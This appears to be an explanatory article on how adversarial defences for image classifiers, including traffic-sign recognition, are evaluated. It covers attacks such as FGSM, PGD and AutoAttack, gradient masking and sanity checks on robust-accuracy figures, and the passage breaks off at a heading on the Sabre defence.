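# Sanity checks for evaluations of adversarial defences, and their use in audits of driving perception

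## How adversarial defences are tested, and why a good score can mislead

An adversarial example is an input altered, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. An adversarial defence is a change to the model, its training or the processing of its inputs that is meant to make such examples harder to find. To test a defence, researchers run an attack program that alters each image in a test set within the limit, then count how many the model still classifies correctly. That count depends on the attack as well as the model, and much of the trouble in this field comes from forgetting this.

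In *Evaluating the Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classification*, Tadessa, Iyangar and Chowdhury (2025) trained a small neural network to sort photographs of American road signs into 47 classes. The network takes a colour image of 128 × 128 pixels, gives each class a score, and picks the class with the highest score. It classified 84.93% of unaltered test images correctly. Accuracy fell to 17.26% when the researchers shifted the pixel values by a small amount (ε = 0.10 in their notation) in directions computed from the network's parameters. A multi-step version of the same attack reduced it to 5.19%.

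Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear score to explain why small changes to an input can have large effects. A linear score is the sum of each input value times a weight. If an attacker may change each value by at most ε, moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε·m·n, where n is the number of input values and m is the average size of a weight. A 128 × 128 colour image has 49,152 values, so with ε at about 3% of the pixel range, the score rises by about 1,500 times the average size of a weight. Random noise of the same size has an expected effect of zero because its positive and negative effects cancel on average. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same effect to occur.

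### What the attacker may do

A threat model states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats it as part of the defence, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivial to refute (an attacker allowed to repaint the whole image can change the answer). An untargeted attack aims for any wrong answer, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one, such as a speed limit in place of a stop sign. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and the defence. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only the model's outputs or a substitute model. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box testing, following the principle from cryptography that security should not depend on keeping the method secret.

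Capability usually takes the form of a perturbation budget, written ε: the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. Write δ for the list of changes to the input values. The two common norms are

‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|  and  ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²).

The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. A standard budget is ε = 8/255 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change all the values at the same time, each by up to 8 levels. For example, a red value of 118 may end up anywhere from 110 to 126.

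The L2 norm instead limits the total change to the image. *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defences by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, uses an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes. Each image has 3,072 values. An attacker could use the whole budget to shift one value by half its range, or spread the budget evenly and shift every value by about 2.3 levels.

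A budget therefore means little without its norm and pixel scale. Tadessa and colleagues rescale their images before classifying them, apparently from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 1, and do not say which scale their ε uses. Their ε of 0.10 could be about 25 pixel levels on the first scale or about 13 on the second.

Carlini and colleagues concede that these budgets do not match what real attackers do well. They justify the practice by arguing that a model that fails against such small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too.

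### From a single step to AutoAttack

Training a network relies on a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when the network with parameters θ gives a poor answer for image x with true label y. Training computes how the loss changes with the parameters and adjusts them to lower it. An attacker can hold the parameters still, compute how the loss changes with each pixel, and adjust the pixels to raise it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this once:

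x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)).

Here ∇ₓ L, the gradient, lists the slope of the loss in each pixel value, and the sign keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative. Every pixel value with a nonzero slope therefore moves by the full ε. For a simple linear classifier, this is the most damaging change within the budget. In a deep network, the slopes change as the pixel values move, so a direction that raises the loss at first may no longer do so by the end of the step. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than optimal.

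Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ),

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. For an L∞ budget the projection is plain clipping. Take the red value of 118 again, with a budget of 8 levels and steps of 2. After four upward steps it stands at 126. A fifth step would take it to 128, and the projection puts it back to 126. If the slope later changes sign, the value can come down again. Attackers usually start PGD from a random point inside the budget, often several times over, and keep the most damaging result. PGD has become the standard attack for benchmarks, according to *Adversarial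 Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

A classifier can seem nearly immune to a one-step attack but still be vulnerable to an attack with many steps. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, attacked several classifiers of German road signs with ε = 0.03. One of them, an AlexNet (an early and fairly simple image network), scored 94.28% on clean images and 92.95% under FGSM, a one-step attack. Ten steps of PGD with the same ε reduced its accuracy to 46.90%.

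Some attacks need no gradient from the target model. Score-based attacks query the model repeatedly and either keep the image changes that lower its confidence in the right answer or use the differences in confidence to estimate a gradient numerically. Decision-based attacks use only the predicted label but need many more queries. Carlini and colleagues say it is not unusual for black-box attacks to use more than 100,000 queries per image. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a similar model as a substitute, uses full knowledge of it to build adversarial examples, and tries them on the target. This often works because different models tend to fail on the same altered images.

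Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined several of these ideas into AutoAttack, which requires no tuning by the user. Two of its four parts are versions of PGD with different loss functions. They begin with a step of 2ε and halve it when progress stalls. A further part, called FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the answer, and the last, Square Attack, is a random search that uses only the model's scores. An image counts as broken if any of the four breaks it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from published defence papers and got a lower accuracy than the papers had reported in all cases but one. In 13 cases the gap exceeded 10 percentage points. (In the exceptional case AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a result that had taken PGD with 180 restarts.)

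### Adversarial training

The usual baseline defence turns the attack into a training method. For each batch of training images, the developer runs an attack on the current model and then updates the parameters so that the model classifies the altered images correctly. Mądry and colleagues express the aim as

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

that is, parameters with the lowest average loss when the attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. PGD supplies an approximate answer to the inner maximisation.

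Adversarial training with a weak attack produces a defence that looks stronger than it is. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit classifier with FGSM, its error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained on FGSM examples with large perturbation budgets learn to handle that narrow set of examples but show no robustness to PGD. Training with PGD has held up much better, and researchers still compare new methods against it, for instance in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026).

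Even when a defence works, its score varies widely depending on the attack used. The figures below, from Mądry and colleagues, are for a single CIFAR-10 model trained with PGD and attacked with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| Transfer: 7-step PGD on a copy without the defence | 86.0% |
| Transfer: 7-step PGD on a separately trained copy with the defence | 64.2% |
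| FGSM on the model itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

On the version of this model that its makers released, AutoAttack left 44.04%. The true figure may be lower still.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that stay correctly classified under every allowed perturbation. For N test images xᵢ with labels yᵢ and a classifier f,

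R(ε) = (1/N) · Σᵢ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1[ f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ ],

where 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. One bad δ is enough to turn an image's term into 0. No attack tries every δ. It settles on one perturbation per image, call it aᵢ, and yields the measured accuracy under attack,

M(ε) = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[ f(xᵢ + aᵢ) = yᵢ ].

Since aᵢ is one of the allowed perturbations, the minimum over all of them cannot exceed the value at aᵢ. This holds for every image, so R(ε) ≤ M(ε). The two are equal only if the attack succeeds on every image where success is possible.

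Suppose a classifier gets 940 of 1,000 signs right and an attack then breaks 400 of those. Anyone can confirm these 400 failures by running the model on the altered images. The attack failed on the other 540, but adversarial examples may still exist for them. Measured accuracy under attack is therefore 54%, while true robust accuracy could be anything from 0 to 54%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the resulting asymmetry: a single working attack defeats a defence, so the defender has to show that no attack can work.

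There are too many possible altered images to check them all. Each of the 49,152 values in the road-sign image can change by up to 8 levels in either direction, which gives it up to 17 settings. Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. No efficient general method is known for NP-hard problems, and most computer scientists expect none.

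Mathematical certificates approach the figure from below. In randomised smoothing, which Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, review, the system classifies many copies of the image with added random noise and answers with the most frequent class. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the top class has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, then no change with an L2 norm below

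r = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, r is about 0.32. Such guarantees often fall far short of a model's actual robustness, especially if its training did not prepare for them, so most papers report attacks.

Many of those papers also call the result "robust accuracy". *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), for example, uses the term for accuracy under one fixed attack, 20-step PGD. Such a score is only an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy, so the looser usage is harmless only when the score is zero, as it was for an undefended model in the same paper that got 0 of 10,000 images right under attack. Any higher score could overstate robustness. Gao and colleagues' undefended AlexNet scored 46.90%, which may well have been only because ten attack steps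 were too few.

### When the gradient misleads

An attack can also fail because the gradient that guides it is useless, even though the same adversarial examples still exist. This is called gradient masking, and either a defence or a bug can cause it. Athalye and colleagues call it obfuscated gradients when the defence's design makes it unavoidable.

Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the network receives the image. Values of 118 and 119 both become 112, so a small change has no effect, the gradient is zero, and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. FGSM returns the original image and PGD returns its random starting point, so the defended model scores about as well as it does on clean or slightly noisy images. But 121 rounds to 128, so an attacker can change the network's input by 16 by raising 118 only 3 levels, well within a budget of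 8. The rounding has hidden the adversarial examples from the attack and, for this pixel, enlarged the attacker's change.

Athalye and colleagues devised backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which gives an attacker a usable gradient even when a defence rounds the image. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the original image is the slope of the rounding step times the gradient at the rounded image. The slope is zero, so the product is zero too. BPDA runs the model forwards with the real rounding, so that the loss is the true one, but uses a slope of 1 when it computes the gradient backwards. This is reasonable because rounding returns roughly what went in. For other non-differentiable parts, the attacker computes the gradient using a smooth function that behaves similarly. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack tends to need more steps.

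If a defence shifts or resizes each image at random before classifying it, a gradient computed for one random draw may point the wrong way for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many draws to look for a change that works for most of them. When Croce and Hein averaged over 20 draws per step in the PGD parts of AutoAttack, the accuracy of one randomised defence fell from a reported 52.8% to 26.3%.

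BPDA and EOT are building blocks for adaptive attacks, which are attacks designed for the particular defence under test. Athalye and colleagues used such attacks to examine nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference of 2018. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks broke six of those completely and one partially, within the threat models chosen in the defences' original papers.

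Masking does not require a strange component. The usual loss has a vanishing gradient once the model's confidence in the right class is so close to 100% that the computer rounds the difference away, and multiplying all of a network's final scores by a large constant produces that confidence without changing a single answer. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model of this kind. Their PGD variant with the usual loss left it at 79.67%, barely below its clean accuracy of 81.30%, while the variant with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores left 41.16%. (The model's own authors had reported 43.17%, so the trap had evidently not caught them.)

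For another CIFAR-10 defence, the original paper reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, mostly through its gradient-free part, and when Croce and colleagues restarted that part 30 times, accuracy dropped to 7.40%. A robust model under a good attack could also have scored 52.4%, so the score alone could not show whether the model was strong or the attack was weak. Checks that need little compute, such as repeating the attack with a budget large enough to erase the image, help to distinguish the two cases.

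## The basic checks and why they must hold

### Where the checks came from

Athalye and colleagues re-examined nine defences from papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations. Each defence had been presented as robust to white-box attacks. Seven had obfuscated gradients, and new attacks reduced the accuracy of four of these to 0%, two to 5% and 9%, and one to 55%. (These figures exclude the adversarial training that some of the papers added to the defence.) The other two defences, both forms of adversarial training, kept 47% and 15% accuracy.

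Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs that a gradient attack is failing because of masking: a one-step attack beats a many-step attack, a black-box attack beats a white-box attack, an attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some images, random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed, and a larger perturbation budget doesn't raise the success rate. They warned that the list may not cover every case of masking. Mądry and colleagues had already run all five tests on their adversarially trained model, the one that kept 47% accuracy.

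In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini (2018) expanded this into general advice on a web page, which a larger group replaced with a full checklist in February 2019. Carlini and colleagues included each item because they knew of several broken evaluations in which it would have revealed the flaw. But they call the list "neither necessary nor sufficient". Some of the strongest defences do not satisfy every item, while a worthless defence probably could, and a later section describes defences that passed such checks and were still broken. Researchers proposing new defences soon began to work from these documents. For example, Addepalli, B.S. and colleagues (2020) write in *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* that they follow the guidelines of both the 2018 paper and the 2019 checklist.

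### The checks in one table

| What to run | What to expect | What a violation suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The defended model on unaltered images | Accuracy close to that of the undefended model | The defence damages ordinary performance, perhaps by discarding the image's content |
| A one-step and a many-step attack at the same budget | Lower accuracy under the many-step attack | The many-step attack gets stuck, or its steps are too few or badly sized |
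| A white-box gradient attack, then gradient-free and transfer attacks | Lower accuracy under the white-box attack, with few images that only the others break | Masked gradients |
| Random noise within the budget, at least 10,000 draws per image | No errors on images that survived the gradient attack | The gradient attack misses even easy adversarial examples |
| The same attack with twice as many steps | No further fall in accuracy | The attack stopped too early |
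| The same attack on the model without its defence | Accuracy near zero | The attack is faulty, or some other component disables it |
| The same attack at a series of growing budgets | Accuracy that never rises | The attack fails on images it could have broken |
| The same attack at half the pixel range, then at the full range | At most chance level at half, zero at full | The attack does not work at that budget, or the budget is in the wrong units |

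Most of these expectations hold because an attacker with more options can ignore the extra ones, and so need not do worse. An attacker with full knowledge of a model can always run a black-box attack, and an attacker allowed many steps can take one large step and stop. However, this reasoning applies to the best attack of each kind, and a particular implementation may be weaker than the best one. For example, PGD with ten tiny steps can do worse than FGSM on an ordinary model, because the steps may not use up the perturbation budget.

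When a black-box attack breaks an image that survived the gradient attack, the gradient attack has missed an adversarial example. Carlini and colleagues advise checking whether such images have anything in common. They also recommend counting an image as broken if any of the attacks breaks it. If one attack breaks images 1 to 60 out of 100 and another breaks images 31 to 80, the defended model's accuracy is 40% under the first attack and 50% under the second, but it classifies only 20% of the images correctly under both.

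Random noise is such a weak attack that if it succeeds on images that survived a gradient attack, the gradient attack is probably flawed. Consider a linear score with n = 3,072 input values and weights that all have size m. If each input moves up or down by ε at random, the shift in the score has a standard deviation of ε·m·√n, about one fifty-fifth of the worst-case shift, ε·m·n. The largest shift in 100,000 random draws is typically a little over four standard deviations, or about 8% of the worst case, compared with about 5% for 100 draws. A model can therefore withstand any practical number of random draws and still fail under a gradient attack, so this check can reveal a flawed attack, but passing it is little evidence that the attack is sound.

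The number of steps an attack needs depends on the model. Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps of one pixel level each, though they cite a case that needed a million. They see few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000. Doubling the number of steps is an easy way to check whether the tester stopped too soon.

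An undefended image classifier almost always fails under a PGD attack, so a tester can learn nothing about a defended model from an attack that cannot break an undefended one. The comparison is most useful when the tester removes only the protective parts and keeps the developers' other changes. If the stripped model still looks robust, one of those other changes is probably disabling the attack. For a randomised defence, Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the random draw. The attack should then succeed, and it should succeed less often as the randomness is restored.

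### Why accuracy cannot rise with the budget

Write B(ε) for the set of perturbations whose norm is at most ε. If ε₁ ≤ ε₂, every member of B(ε₁) also belongs to B(ε₂). Let rᵢ(ε) be image i's term in the formula for robust accuracy R(ε): a minimum over B(ε), equal to 1 if the image survives every allowed perturbation and 0 otherwise. A minimum over a larger set cannot be higher than a minimum over a smaller set inside it, so rᵢ(ε₂) ≤ rᵢ(ε₁). Averaging over the test images gives

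R(ε₂) ≤ R(ε₁).

The argument holds for any network, norm or data. It still holds when pixel values must stay between black and white, because this requirement removes the same perturbations from both sets.

Measured accuracy under attack can rise as the budget grows, because the attack starts a new search at each budget. Suppose an attack on 100 images breaks images 1 to 50 at a budget of 4/255 and images 41 to 85 at 8/255. Measured accuracy rises from 50% to 55%. But the perturbations that broke images 1 to 40 at 4/255 are still allowed at 8/255, so the second search missed 40 adversarial examples that the tester already had.

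A running minimum repairs the curve. At each budget, the tester counts an image as broken if any run at that budget or a smaller one broke it:

M*(ε) = (1/N) · Σᵢ min over ε′ ≤ ε of 1[ f(xᵢ + aᵢ(ε′)) = yᵢ ],

where aᵢ(ε′) is the perturbation the attack found for image i at budget ε′. In the example this gives 15% at 8/255. Taking the minimum of the two averages instead would give only 50%, so it pays to keep the results for each image. The repaired figure is still an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better one. It does nothing for the attack itself, which has very likely missed other images at both budgets.

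According to Carlini's web page, attack success should be "monotonically increasing" with the size of the change. Under the 2019 checklist, the tester should verify that a larger budget "strictly increases" success. This requirement is too strong because an attack that has already broken every image cannot break more, and two nearby budgets may well break the same images in a finite test set. Only a fall in success contradicts the derivation, although a plateau above zero is still worth investigating.

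Small rises can also come from chance. PGD with a new random starting point may fail on a few borderline images that it broke on the previous run, and a randomised defence may give a different output the second time. A tester can avoid most of these rises by starting the attack at each budget from the perturbation that worked at the previous budget.

### Why a grey image sets a ceiling

On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, no value is more than 0.5 away from 0.5. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.5 can therefore choose

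δ = 0.5 − x

for every pixel value x, and turn any photograph into the same uniform grey square. A deterministic classifier gives that square one answer, say class c. Only the images whose true class is c can survive this attack, so

R(0.5) ≤ share of class c ≤ share of the largest class.

Addepalli and colleagues note that CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images are spread equally over the ten classes, so a deterministic model shown the same grey square in place of every image can score at most 10%. Randomness in the model does not raise this limit on expected accuracy. If the model answers class k to the grey square with probability qₖ, and class k makes up a share pₖ of the test set, its expected accuracy is Σₖ qₖpₖ, which is no more than the largest pₖ.

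This ceiling is the chance level, the best score a model can get without any information about the particular input. Carlini and colleagues refer to "random guessing", which gives the same score when the classes are equally common, but in road-sign datasets they usually aren't. In a test set with 47 classes where the most common sign accounts for 9% of the images, uniform guessing would score about 2%, but a model that always names the most common sign would score 9%, so the chance level is 9%. Segmentation and detection need their own chance levels, which are derived in later sections.

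If a measured accuracy is above the ceiling, the attack did worse than painting every image grey, which takes no gradient or search. The measurement therefore doesn't show that the model is unusually robust. The next section is about Sabre, a defence whose reported accuracy was impossible.

Chance level is only a ceiling, though, and a working attack should normally end well below it. The grey square spares the images of class c, but at the same budget the attacker may choose any other image within 0.5 of the original, and one of those will usually fool the model. With a budget of 1, every possible image is within reach. Suppose the model gives at least two different answers across all possible images. Then for any test image x with label y there is some image z that the model does not classify as y, and the perturbation z − x turns one into the other. Hence

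R(1) = 0.

If a CIFAR-10 curve levels off at exactly 10%, a likely explanation is that the model gives every heavily altered image the same answer and the attack fails to find images that get a different one. This result is within the ceiling but still shows that the attack is weak.

Most models should fail long before the perturbation reaches 0.5, the size at which any image can be turned into a grey square. Carlini and colleagues observe that L∞ noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable, while people can often still read a handwritten digit at 0.3. High accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 0.25 is therefore suspicious, though it is provably impossible only at 0.5.

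The budget needed to turn any image uniform grey depends on the pixel scale and the norm. If the software rescales images to the range from −1 to 1, the budget must be 1 in those units, and 0.5 covers only half the distance. For an L2 budget, a CIFAR-10 image with pixels from 0 to 1 can be up to 0.5 · √3,072 ≈ 27.7 from uniform grey, about 55 times the budget of 0.5 that *RobustBench* uses. Tighter limits exist for particular datasets. On the MNIST benchmark of handwritten digits, the median L2 distance from an image to the most similar one with a different label is below 9, so Carlini and colleagues rule out any claim that attacks need a median change larger than 9.

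### A linear classifier with a known answer

For a linear classifier the true curve is easy to compute, which makes it possible to see exactly how an attack goes wrong. Let the score be s(x) = Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ + b, and let the classifier answer "stop" if the score is positive and "yield" if it is negative. An attacker with L∞ budget ε can shift the score by at most ε · Σⱼ |wⱼ|, so a correctly classified image survives until ε reaches its margin,

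d = |s(x)| / Σⱼ |wⱼ|.

If pixel levels run from 0 to 255, the absolute values of the weights add up to 40, and an image scores 280, then the image's margin is 280/40 = 7 levels.

Suppose that ten test images, five of each sign, have margins of 3, 5, 7, 10, 13, 18, 25, 35, 50 and 90 levels, and that no pixel hits black or white before its image changes class. Now run PGD from the original images with steps of 2 levels. The gradient of a linear score has the same sign everywhere, so every step goes in the best possible direction. But ten steps of 2 levels cannot move a pixel value more than 20 levels, whatever the budget. With k steps of size α, the measured curve is

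M(ε) = R( min(ε, kα) ).

| Budget (levels) | True robust accuracy | PGD, 10 steps of 2 | PGD, 20 steps of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 8 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 16 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 32 | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| 64 | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| 128 | 0% | 40% | 20% |

The ten-step curve never rises. At 128 levels, just over half the pixel range, it is at 40%, below the chance level of 50% for two equally common signs. A tester who checked only for a rise or for a score above chance would miss the problem. The plateau shows that the attack is too weak, and so does doubling the steps at 64 levels, which halves the measured accuracy from 40% to 20%.

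At a budget of 8 levels, though, ten steps are enough, since the attack can travel 20 levels. The plateau shows that the tester did not adjust the attack for the larger budgets, but it does not undermine the result at 8 levels. Likewise, doubling the steps at 8 levels would not reveal the problem at 64, because each check applies only to the budget at which the tester ran it.

The number of steps multiplied by the step size should therefore exceed the largest budget in the sweep. In this example, a random starting point does not make up for a shortfall, because its upward and downward shifts largely cancel in the score. In a deep network, the best direction changes along the way, so the total distance the attack can move needs to be well above the budget. As a rule of thumb, Carlini and colleagues suggest that the number of steps should be proportional to the budget divided by the step size.

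### Two published sweeps

Two defence papers report results at the same four budgets on CIFAR-10, each as part of a test for all five of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs. In *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) add a second network that learns how adversarial noise changes a classifier's answers and uses this to recover the right label. In *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) train on adversarial examples in which pixels with little influence on the answer may change less. Both papers use PGD to attack a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network.

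| L∞ budget | Zhou and colleagues, 40 steps | Zhang and colleagues, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.72% | 83.42% |
| 8/255 | 44.83% | 43.65% |
| 16/255 | 26.59% | 10.70% |
| 32/255 | 14.66% | 0.49% |
| 64/255 | 8.12% | 0% |

Both curves fall at every step, and both papers report 0% accuracy at a much larger budget, so both sweeps pass the two central checks. (Zhou and colleagues print this budget as 255/25, presumably a slip for 255/255.) The two models look almost equally robust at 8/255, but at 32/255 Zhou and colleagues' model still gets about one image in seven right, whereas the other gets one in two hundred.

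The attack's reach could explain part of the difference. Zhou and colleagues used steps of 0.007, so 40 steps can change a pixel by at most 0.28, or about 71 levels. If they kept that setting throughout, the attack could go only slightly beyond a budget of 64 levels. But with a budget of 16 levels, it could go more than four times as far as the budget allowed, so reach alone is a poor explanation for the difference between 26.59% and 10.70%.

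The model may be more robust at those budgets, or its gradients may be harder for attacks to use. Other results in the same paper suggest the second explanation is right, at least in part. Under two L2 attacks with a stated budget of 0.5, the model scored 43.17% and 10.63%, so the weaker attack missed adversarial examples for at least 32% of the images. At 8/255, the model scored 44.83% under PGD and 39.43% under AutoAttack, a gap of more than 5 points. The gap for Zhang and colleagues' model was about 2 points (43.65% to 41.74%). Running AutoAttack at 16/255 and 32/255 would have helped to show which explanation is correct.

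The other warning signs were absent in both papers, but the tests were not equally demanding. Transfer attacks from an ordinary adversarially trained model left accuracy at 70.13% and 59.17%, far above the white-box figures, as it should be. To test random noise, Zhou and colleagues drew 100,000 samples around each image that had survived PGD, while Zhang and colleagues drew only 100. Neither group found an adversarial example.

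The one-step comparison seems to be a weaker check than it should be. Zhou and colleagues report 76.81% accuracy under one step of PGD, and Zhang and colleagues report 76.31%, both within about 7 points of accuracy on unaltered images. A single FGSM step at the same budget had lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' model by about 31 points. The most likely reason for the difference is that "one step" here meant one small step of PGD rather than a step of the full budget. Forty small steps are almost always a stronger attack than one, so a comparison of that kind was very unlikely to fail.

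Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of PGD steps. Accuracy under attack was 45.20% with 10 steps, 43.20% with 40, 43.08% with 80 and 42.93% with 100. Doubling the steps from 40 to 80 lowered accuracy by only 0.12 points, so the attack had nearly converged. AutoAttack still lowered it further, to 41.74%. Doubling the steps shows whether an attack has reached its limit, but a different attack may reduce accuracy further.

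Both papers conclude that their defences do not mask gradients. The absence of five warning signs does not justify so strong a conclusion, as Athalye and colleagues' caution about the list makes clear. For Zhou and colleagues' model, the disagreement between the two L2 attacks is a further reason to doubt it.

### The whole curve from one run

PGD and FGSM work within a fixed budget, so a sweep over ten budgets takes ten runs. A minimum-norm attack looks instead for the smallest change that produces an error. If it finds a change of size dᵢ for image i (with dᵢ = 0 for images the model already gets wrong), a single run gives the accuracy at every budget:

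M(ε) = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[ dᵢ > ε ].

For the ten road signs above, a perfect minimum-norm attack would return the ten margins, and sorting them would give the true curve. On a real network, the attack returns distances at least as large as the true margins, so its curve lies on or above the true one.

An accuracy curve from a minimum-norm attack can never rise as the budget grows, however bad the attack, because an image that breaks at one budget counts as broken at all larger ones. A smoothly falling curve is therefore no evidence that the attack works, and the tester has to rely on the other checks, such as comparing the attack with a different one image by image.

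Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, get a similar curve from fixed-budget attacks by running a binary search on each image. They start at 128 levels, try a smaller budget if the attack succeeds and a larger one if it fails, and repeat until they locate the threshold to within one pixel level, which takes about eight runs. The search assumes that an attack that succeeds at some budget would also succeed at larger ones. This may be false for a faulty attack, and the threshold then depends on which budgets were tried. The threshold is still an upper bound on the true minimum, since every success is a real adversarial example.

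Dong and colleagues tested 16 models, most of them defences, and plotted accuracy against both the budget and the number of attack steps or queries. They found that the ranking of two defences could change as either one varied, so a comparison at one budget and one number of steps may not hold at others.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) takes this further by combining many minimum-norm attacks. For each image, it keeps the smallest distance any attack in the pool found, and it calls the resulting curve the attack frontier. This is the lowest upper bound the pool can provide. The area between an individual attack's curve and the frontier then measures how much that attack misses, at least relative to the pool.

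Running the full pool takes a lot of computation, so they also select combinations of attacks that stay close to the frontier with 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the model. They built the combinations on 17 defences and tested them on 13 others, using 1,000 images for each. At the usual L2 budgets, the largest combination did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 and left accuracy 1.5 points lower on average. For L∞ changes, which the field has studied most, it matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 of the 13 and left accuracy 0.2 points higher on average. The new method therefore offers no gain at the standard L∞ budgets, and for L∞ changes it is mainly useful for supplying the rest of the curve.

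Testing at other perturbation budgets can change which defence looks more robust. On CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5, accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.1% for a model trained against L∞ changes and 58.9% for one trained against a mixture of norms. At larger budgets the order reverses. Across the range of L2 budgets that Scionis and colleagues tried, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking.

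Since extra queries can only lower a curve, Scionis and colleagues suggest that developers skip the last 8,000 queries on a new defence if its curve after 4,000 already lies below an established defence's curve after 12,000. This is a sensible way to save computer time, but the comparison does not prove that the established defence is more robust, because its curve is also an upper bound and a better attack might lower it further.

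Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their frontier is only as good as the pool of attacks used to build it, which contains only white-box gradient attacks. They therefore say that the frontier does not faithfully evaluate defences with obfuscated gradients or non-differentiable parts. The basic checks matter most for these defences. A tester would need to add gradient-free attacks to the pool before trusting the frontier on them.

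### Refusals, constant answers and small samples

Some defences can refuse to classify inputs that look suspicious. The grey-square argument assumes that every input receives a class, so it does not apply to these defences unchanged. If a model refuses the grey square and the tester counts a refusal as a successful defence, accuracy at ε = 0.5 can legitimately exceed chance level. At ε = 1, accuracy should still be zero, provided that the model accepts and classifies at least some images from two different classes, because the attacker can replace any test image with an accepted image of another class.

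Counting refusals as successes also rewards a model that refuses everything. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask for the effect of refusals on unaltered images, ideally as a curve showing how many the model rejects at each rejection threshold. They add that in some settings it may be acceptable to refuse adversarial examples but not merely noisy inputs, such as a sign photographed in poor light.

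A constant classifier breaks the expected pattern even when the attack works correctly. A model that answers "horse" to every CIFAR-10 image scores 10% with no attack and 10% at any perturbation budget, because a tenth of the images are horses and no perturbation can change its answer. The first check in the table catches this, which is one reason to report accuracy on unaltered images next to every robustness figure.

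Sampling noise affects only some of the checks. With 1,000 test images and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so a 1-point difference between two defences tested on different samples could easily be due to chance. The rule that robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget holds for each image separately, so if the tester uses the same images at every budget, sampling noise does not affect it, however few images there are.

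The ceiling, by contrast, depends on the sample. In a random sample of 100 CIFAR-10 images, the largest class will typically have about 15 members rather than 10. A model that assigns the grey square to that class could then score 15% at ε = 0.5 without any error in the evaluation. The tester should therefore compute the ceiling from the labels of the images used.

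## The Sabre defence: a reported accuracy that was impossible

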